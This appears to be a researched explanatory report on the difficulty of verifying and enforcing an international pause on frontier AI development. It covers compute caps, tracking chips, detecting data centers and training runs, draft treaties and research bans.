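# Why a multilateral pause on AI development is hard to enforce

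## What would a pause on AI development have to stop?

A multilateral pause on AI development is an agreement among states to stop developing more capable AI systems for a limited time. No states have agreed to one. Supporters would use the time for safety research and lawmaking. Opponents expect the world to lose medical and economic benefits and any country that cheats to gain a lead. A pause only works if each party can tell whether the others are complying and can respond if they are not. How hard that is depends on what they agree to stop, because some parts of AI development need data centers full of expensive chips, while others need a few skilled people and a modest computer.

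### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers build them from compute (computing power from specialised chips), data (mostly text, code and images) and algorithms (the methods for turning data into a working model). Each model is a list of numbers called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions.

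Training sets these numbers, the model's weights, automatically. The chips run a passage of text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of predictions, the model can write, program and answer questions. Developers then usually train it further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers.

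The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP. This is roughly six times the number of weights in the model multiplied by the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No single chip can do that many operations in a useful time, so developers spread the run over thousands of chips.

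Training produces a file of weights, which its owner can copy like any other file. Running the finished model, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged, and producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. Before either stage, researchers look for better algorithms and better data, mostly by testing ideas in small training runs before paying for a large one. When they succeed, developers can get the same capability from less compute, which is known as algorithmic progress.

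These activities have begun to overlap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who has seen this first-hand as chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation. When a finished model writes code for its successor, the data centre's chips are doing inference. A pause that allows inference might therefore also allow a good deal of development.

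### What "pause" can mean

In the simplest kind of pause, the parties agree that nobody will train a model with more than a set number of FLOP. Runs above this cap need so many chips that outsiders have some hope of noticing them. But a cap alone does not stop progress. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms will keep improving models even if the cap is below the compute that developers commonly use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that held for three years, a run at the cap would match a run that used 27 times as much compute at the start.

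A broader pause would therefore also ban the research behind those gains. This would close the gap in principle, but enforcing it would require checking what scientists are working on, and research leaves far fewer traces than a data center does.

Under a looser version, recently called pacing, developers keep training but take each further step only after meeting certain safety conditions, ideally with confirmation from an outsider. This is a slowdown rather than a pause, since nothing halts for a set time. Inspectors would have to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, which competent people disagree about, instead of measuring a quantity as they would under a cap.

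Whichever version the parties choose, they need both verification and enforcement, which are easily confused. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps the agreement. Enforcement is what others do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. If a state openly announced that it was resuming large training runs, inspections would add nothing, and other states would need a way to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme's detection methods deal with covert violations. For overt ones, they fall back on export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption of the offender's project. Enforcement also depends on verification, because states cannot penalize a project that nobody has found.

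### What the public calls have asked for

Four calls have drawn much of the attention since 2023, and only the oldest of them asks for a pause in the strict sense.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023. The letter's 31,810 signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable". Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the proposal was not a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. The same answer referred to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different measure from "more powerful", and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's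 size. Even a willing laboratory therefore could not have known exactly which models the pause covered.

No pause followed. According to Longterm Wiki's online reference article *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, governments took up AI policy with new urgency, but the companies kept accelerating and invested vast sums in infrastructure.

In October 2025 the same organisation asked for a narrower but much longer halt. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will proceed "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. Early signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's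 *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and Scher and colleagues put the number of people who signed in late 2025 in the tens of thousands. The two-clause statement contains no compute limit and no method of checking compliance. Developers could keep improving today's models until somebody decided that the next one would be superintelligent, and it is unclear who could decide that before the training run.

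In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* noted that the signatories proposed neither a pause nor a slowdown of current models. OpenAI's reply, reported in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The request matters for enforcement mainly because the people making it, who build these systems, believe the world does not yet have the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

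Amodei's essay of September 2026 goes further than the employees did, but in the direction of a slowdown. He proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what its own employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China in the meantime, so he would be seeking a rival's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

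### The fullest draft agreement

None of these texts would be much use to a negotiator. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues tried to write one that would. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers consider superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their draft, the fullest so far, combines a training cap with a ban on research. It could stay in force for decades, which is long for a "pause", but they intend it to end.

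The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of the Executive Council that runs it, and other states could join the council later. The proposal keeps the council small because an agreement about a fast-moving technology needs frequent amendment, and each extra member with a say makes that slower. All other countries would come under the restrictions too, through persuasion if possible and sanctions if not.

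The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit would rule out new training runs on the scale of models that were already somewhat behind the frontier in 2025. By the authors' figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could still use existing models. The authors concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they set the limit low for that reason.

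To enforce the thresholds, the parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If half of that goes into useful work, a small group with sixteen chips could reach the monitored range, which starts at 10²² FLOP, undetected in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the forbidden range, which starts at 10²⁴.

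The research ban would cover work that advances frontier AI and work that would undermine verification, such as ways to train on unmonitored hardware. It would not restrict makers of self-driving cars and other specialised systems. For training runs in the monitored range, developers would have to use approved methods, because a novel method would suggest that someone had done restricted research.

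The authors suggest possible conditions for ending the agreement but don't settle on any. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, might need a track record of several years and a settled consensus that its methods work. There might also have to be strong controls against misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Whether such conditions have been met is a matter of judgement. Finke surveyed earlier arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of their exit rules deal with a single state that wants to leave. A council of experts could make the decision, but governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts and will hesitate to bind themselves in advance. Finke recommends a fixed initial period,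 after which a new organisation, founded at the start, specifies the conditions for ending the agreement. He would also include a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The exit terms affect compliance, because he expects a government that feels it has given up too much sovereignty to be more likely to break the agreement.

Scher and colleagues believe their design would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it in 2025. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

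### The case against, and who would have to join

Opponents of a pause would not want that will to appear. In November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that the benefits are too great to forgo, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so on this view each year of a pause would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. In the September essay he recalled that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

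Amodei runs a company that a pause would hurt, but his opponents concede much of his argument. Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan the loss of beneficial capabilities, the end of the US technological lead, losses for industry and financial markets, and new powers that governments could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable and do not believe that developers will solve alignment in time. Inspections will not settle this disagreement, because it is about how hard the safety problem is.

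The objection that a pause would give up the American lead is largely a doubt about verification, because if China halted too, it could pull ahead only by cheating. Part of the objection holds even if every country complies, since countries behind the leader could keep catching up until they reached the cap. The lead is short in any case. Finke puts it at around seven months over China, and Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six.

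A meaningful pause would have to include both the United States and China. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts under the United Nations, published its first assessment in July 2026. It includes recent estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026), and companies from the two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The estimates can only include known machines, but the two countries are so far ahead of everyone else that moderate errors would not change the conclusion. The remaining 10% still matters, because it amounts to a great many chips compared with a 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next contender would catch up within a couple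 of years.

Even if the United States and China signed an agreement to pause, their compliance would still have to be checked, and four obstacles make that difficult. Firms and states have secrets they want to keep from inspectors. AI companies reveal little about their unfinished work. Research advances, so a limit that is meaningful in the first year may be much less so in the fourth. And the major AI states distrust or reject the UN human rights bodies, such as the Human Rights Council and its independent experts, which could otherwise provide some outside scrutiny of how governments and companies use AI.

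## Which parts of AI development can outsiders detect?

Outsiders can detect the largest training runs because of the equipment they need. Someone has to make and sell the chips, and build, power, cool and staff a building to house them. Each step leaves evidence, but different people hold it, and most kinds of evidence become scarcer as projects get smaller.

### The trail of a large training run

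Outsiders have the fewest sites to watch at the chip manufacturing stage. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins an AI processor to its memory. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these few plants could register every new chip before it ships. Koopmanschap and Barten think a rival plant would currently be too large and complex to build in secret. For now, the manufacturers and their home governments hold the evidence of chip production. Most of those governments are American partners, so China would probably want its own inspectors at the plants.

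Once chips leave the factory, the seller knows who bought them, and customs officers see the shipments declared at their border. Neither necessarily knows where a chip ends up after a resale, and smuggled chips bypass customs altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. More research could probably trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

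Outsiders can know who owns chips without knowing which buildings house them. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that its researchers find sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier research, then use more imagery, permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power capacity and compute. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* adds that they use land use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial pictures of cooling equipment. Anyone who can afford commercial satellite images can do this without the owner's consent.

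Satellite images can also be used to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, and found that company announcements did not always match the activity there. Before construction starts, the public may learn very little about a project. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, reports that men who wanted to buy a farm would not name the company behind the offer. They asked the owner to sign an agreement not to discuss the project, and he refused. Such agreements hide projects from neighbors and competitors, but they would do much less to hide them from a government that can demand to see the contracts.

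Public records of computing infrastructure are least complete for the countries a verifier might most need to check. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data center projects outside the United States, warns that some states deliberately underreport their infrastructure, which leaves gaps, especially for China.

Electricity companies can see signs of a data center in its power use, which is large and nearly constant day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. This pattern doesn't prove that a site is a data center, because cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories have it too. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw as much as 500 MW. A site with its own generators may not appear in a utility's records.

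Finally, an intelligence service or inspectorate can try to talk to the builders, electricians, engineers and researchers who work on a project, all of whom know something about it. They can reveal what a building is for, which an overhead image cannot show. But a small project employs few people, and its managers can choose them for their loyalty.

### How size changes what is visible

The chip time and electricity a training run needs can be calculated from its size. The table assumes that training uses 40% of an H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a run of 10²¹ FLOP takes about 29 chip-days, such as one chip for 29 days or 29 chips for one day. The table also assumes that each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, in line with Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of roughly 10 MW for 10,000 chips.

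| Size of run | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish within 90 days | Power for those chips | Time on 16 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 29 | 1 | 0.001 MW | 2 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 320 | 0.3 MW | 5 years | 3 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 14.5 million | 160,000 | 160 MW | 2,500 years | 4 years |

The smallest run uses about as much power as a microwave oven, too little for any satellite or utility to pick out. The largest uses more power than 100,000 American homes. A run that large is realistic for a leading developer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues wrote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that frontier development was already near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips early that year.

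The run in the middle row, 10²⁴ FLOP, is where the ban begins in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. It would be hard to detect, because 320 chips could finish it within three months and would fit in an ordinary commercial building. The draft therefore sets a 16-chip limit outside monitored facilities, since 16 chips would need years for the same run. The limit only helps if someone knows where the chips are, because a satellite could not find 17 chips, or even 320.

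Two trends make detection harder for inspectors than it appears in the table. Newer chips do more work per watt than the H100, so the same training run fits into a smaller building. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which several sites train one model. The 160,000 chips in the last row could be split among sixteen buildings that each draw 10 MW, none of which would look like a frontier project by itself.

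### Checking a data center that a state has declared

Once a state declares a data center, inspectors only have to check what happens inside it, not find it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause by the United States and China. Under the plan, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centers, and all training would take place in audited clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the steps in more detail.

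Inspectors first have to locate the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of looking for suspicious buildings, because secret buildings may be hard to find and distributed training makes any single building less important. In the low-tech version of this approach, states declare where their chips are and inspectors visit those sites. *Summary*, a 2026 digest of the same work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaties and says states could begin almost immediately.

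In the high-tech version, a chip reports its location. It exchanges messages with servers in known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Each chip would hold a secret key to prove its identity. An attacker who extracts the key can make another device answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart do not think today's chips could prevent a well-funded state from extracting it.

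Next, inspectors count the chips, compare the total with the declaration and install cameras so that nobody can move chips out unnoticed. They can do this with existing technology if they have access and enough time.

Determining what the chips are doing is much harder, because most chips that run AI models can also train them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator log every job and that inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs in another data center that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that any chip time the log doesn't explain is too short for a forbidden training run.

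Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a site's computation to rule out a banned training run. A site with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days in a 90-day period. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 45,000 are still enough for a run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban. To rule out a banned run, they would have to account for about 97% at this site, and for 99.7% at one with 100,000 chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a sceptical analysis, lists three conditions, any one of which would justify confidence that checks on inference substantially slow secret training. One is proof that covers more than 95% of the computation. Its author knows of no prototype that meets any of the three, and considers it an open question whether governments could introduce such checks quickly.

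Another option is to make the hardware bad at training. Chips training a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while sending a user an answer takes very little. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restrict their connection to everything outside the group. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code.

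Inspectors may also be able to detect training by metering a site's power use. In the usual method of large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, which makes the site's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a statistical method can find this rhythm at a site whose operator claims to be doing only inference, provided the meter takes at least two readings a second. Most attempts to disguise the rhythm fail, and the others slow the training or make it less effective.

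A single five-minute stretch of power readings may be weak evidence, but a day contains 288 of them. If the method wrongly flags 1% of stretches at an innocent site and flags 3% at a well-disguised one, the innocent site would produce about three flags a day and the disguised site about nine. Over several days, that difference becomes hard to attribute to chance. In the study, a rule that counts flags this way gave two false alarms in 2,000 day-long runs at innocent sites. This is encouraging because Scher and Thiergart had expected in 2024 that a hostile state's workloads would be difficult to classify from power use. However, the result applies only to training in which the chips work in step, and inspectors would need a meter that the operator cannot tamper with.

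Since each method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend using several at once. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle provide evidence of compliance without the other five:

- Security features inside the chips would make them log traces of their own activity. This would give inspectors the closest view, but some existing chips may need replacing, and a state might not trust the supplier.
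- Network taps would copy the data that chips send each other, so that inspectors can look for discrepancies with the declared jobs.
- Sensors such as power meters would show how much work the chips did in total, and inspectors would check whether the declared jobs add up to it.
- Whistleblower programs would protect and reward staff who report violations.
- Interviews would give inspectors a chance to find inconsistencies in what staff tell them.
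- National intelligence agencies would use informants, intercepted communications and hacking.

Engineers could add taps and sensors to existing data centers. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all the technical layers until they have been researched and tested much more. States could start much sooner on the three layers that rely on people. How well those layers work depends on how many people know about the cheating and whether they can keep it secret. Analysts relying on satellite images are too easy to fool, so Baker and colleagues treat the images as a supplement rather than a seventh layer.

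*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes, for example, that developers can spread training over distant sites with hardly any loss of efficiency and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. It judges that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. In the scheme it outlines, states would install special monitoring hardware and build a data center that all sides have verified, where inspectors could run checks without exposing secrets. Without cooperation, a state could learn only broad facts about another's AI development, such as how much it invests in compute and power.

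Not everyone thinks good checks need five years of research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside a laboratory's staff, question them and physically examine the hardware could make it "extremely difficult" to hide an unapproved training run. The disagreement is mostly about how much access inspectors would have. Scher and Thiergart also say that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. States could therefore have fairly good checks soon if they let foreign inspectors watch their most valuable computers at close range. The research is needed largely to avoid giving inspectors that access.

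### The size at which enforcement breaks down

All of this covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals dealt mostly with chips already under monitoring.

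Researchers looked for the amount of compute below which each enforcement task stops working. They found no clear threshold for overseeing monitored chips, because in the worst case inspectors can cut the power to the whole building, or for controlling new chips, because governments could halt production at a handful of factories. Both tasks get more expensive as the compute limit falls, but they remain possible. The search for undeclared chips stops working below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, even if nobody is trying to hide them.

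Large data centers are easier to detect than small ones, mostly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery but takes up only about 2,000 square metres. That combination looks unusual from above, since only about 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Power records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite and that probably undercounts China, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these.

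The figure of 10,000 rests on one public study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses do not establish the smallest size that can be detected. A searcher might find smaller sites with more effort or with an intelligence agency's tools.

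Whether a violator would need a site above the breaking point, and so large enough to find, depends on the pause's cap on training compute. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four of the eight proposals set a firm limit on training: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 10,000 H100s about eight years, so a violator would need a larger, detectable site to break the two loosest limits. The same 10,000 chips could break the strictest limit in three days. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

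A stricter cap would have to rely on records from chip factories and chip owners. If every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, the search for hidden chips only has to succeed once, at the start of the agreement. Any chips missed then would stay unmonitored until they wore out or someone revealed them.

### Finding a data center that a state is hiding

Larger sites can stay hidden if the owner is a government that is trying to deceive the searchers. It can disguise a building, control who comes near it and punish people who talk. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that under active concealment, nobody could be fully confident that there were no hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a secret project could complete the largest run in the table in about five months. They give only a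 rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster, based on production figures, of about a million chips, which is roughly the number that nobody can account for.

They give no probability of finding such a site and no estimate of how long it would take. Both depend on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining their methods, which is hard to judge from public information. The existing numbers cover only how large a site has to be before someone could find it, so the chance of finding one is still a matter of opinion.

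Some analysts are confident that a secret AI project would be caught or would fall behind. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that combining several methods would make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could hide a training run spread across many sites. The paper defends MIRI's own draft agreement and assumes that the agreement's chip controls are in force. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, report the claim that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centers that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with open projects.

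The 99% figure still leaves about 200,000 of the 20.2 million chips. If each matched an H100, they could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. A cheat would first have to bring them together or link them across many sites, and the risk of discovery is greatest at that step. The claim about keeping up also depends on the open projects continuing to advance. In a full pause they would stop, so even a slow covert project would gain on them.

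The best way to find a large hidden site is probably through the many workers needed to build and operate it. An electrician who wired the site knows things that an analyst can't learn from satellite images of what looks like a warehouse. Of the same six layers, only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work are of much use when the government denies that the site exists.

Finding a site late may be little better than not finding it. In Gan's illustrative model, a country six months behind a leader that has stopped needs about twelve months to catch up. The leader has nine months to respond if it discovers the cheating after three months, but only one if it discovers it after eleven. Small violations leave even less time. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips would finish in three days, and the owner could copy the weights elsewhere before inspectors arrived.

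## Why is a halt to research harder to verify than a halt to large training runs?

A halt to research is harder to verify because forbidden research may need only a dozen people and one server, while a forbidden training run needs hundreds or thousands of chips. The product of research can also be an idea short enough to memorise. Some proposals restrict research anyway, because a cap on training does not stop models from improving.

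### Why a training cap leaks

Scher and colleagues worry that if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these machines and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the Transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Steady progress would give the parties some warning that their compute cap was becoming too loose, but a jump might not. Someone might also develop an entirely different approach to AI that needs little compute.

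This is why their draft agreement includes a research ban. The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 also involves slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### How little equipment a new idea can need

Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, so a limit on compute might slow research without a separate ban. Barnett (2025), a co-author of the draft agreement, tried to estimate by how much in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He chose Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had published a lot of detail. He listed 36 innovations that went into pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and noted how fast the hardware was.

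The Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, and one H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. Other innovations needed many chips, but only briefly. Testing ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among chips, took very little computation but used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, and about half under a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2's training, around 10²¹ FLOP. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The draft agreement lets anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Based on the figures in Barnett's appendix, 16 chips running for 90 days could have repeated the published experiments behind roughly half of the innovations.

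The hardware result is less reliable than the one for total operations. The appendix gives a hardware speed for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and ten of the other 13 were compute-heavy, taking more than 10²² FLOP. Barnett also counted only published experiments, so he missed failed ones, later work showing that an idea still worked in large models, and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He left out post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind newer reasoning models. On the other hand, most of these researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

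The compute used to develop a new innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took a negligible amount. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow research, but the search for undeclared data centers begins to work only at sites with 10,000 chips.

### Do good ideas have to be tested at scale?

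If the benefits of the best ideas appear only in large models, a small hidden group will have trouble finding those ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models (1.6 million to 29 million weights) and removing well-known improvements one at a time. It measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. A gain of ten means the new method needs a tenth of the compute to match the old one.

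Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and the later refinements to the Transformer seemed to help about equally at every size tested. But the Transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced, the LSTM, grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When the researchers extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, the gap grew to more than 300 times. They attribute 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, both of which help more at larger scales.

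A researcher with only a few chips might mistake an important idea for a minor one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make better algorithms harder to discover as well as to use. This is the best reply to Barnett's result, because a group that keeps testing its ideas in bigger models also becomes easier to find.

This result is not settled, though. The experiments were tiny by current standards, the largest numbers are extrapolations, and the list of innovations ends in 2023. An earlier statistical analysis of published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), considered a similar effect and found it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the newer finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour scale because their compute was growing. If compute were capped, they would have a strong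 reason to look for methods that work on a few chips.

Some improvements to AI models help at any size, so they can be found with small experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found that several of these gave small test models a combined gain of up to 3.5x, while the methods it had classed as dependent on scale made the small models worse. A hidden group with 16 chips could probably keep finding improvements that work at any size. It would be less likely to recognise the next Transformer, but it might still do so, since the original Transformer experiments were so small.

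### Who might break a research ban?

The number of people inspectors would have to watch depends on how much skill a violator needs. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named for six leading models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that publish no such list, they estimated in 2025 that the top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred were critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A determined intelligence service could keep track of 5,000 people, but tracking millions would require mass surveillance.

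In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who is also the lead author of the draft agreement, describes how governments might check compliance with a research ban. The paper considers three kinds of violator. The first is a secret state project with good security and perhaps its own hidden data center. The second is an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is highly capable but well known and mostly law-abiding. The third is a rogue academic or small group with few resources and possibly an ideological motive, who would make slow progress unless they found a new approach.

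He expects most people to stop once the research is a crime. He informally estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Even if he is right, 5,000 people would shrink only to between 50 and 500, which is about the size of the critical group. A law would also do little to deter scientists whose government had ordered them to continue.

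Scher lists 28 mechanisms, a few of which prevent violations rather than detect them:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations with the skills to break the ban | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training for new methods, monitoring of inference |
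| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Security for model weights and unpublished algorithms |

Scher presents the paper as early work and ranks the mechanisms informally. He thinks the first two listed below are the best ways to find covert projects.

States would set up secure, anonymous channels for whistleblowers to report violations, and could pay them for doing so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, cancels any confidentiality contract that would silence them, and makes retaliation itself a violation. It doesn't offer payment, because governments may see that as bribing their citizens to betray them.

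Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to suppress reports. This works only if the host government allows the meetings, and a government running a secret project won't. People inside such a project would have to contact inspectors on their own, at great risk.

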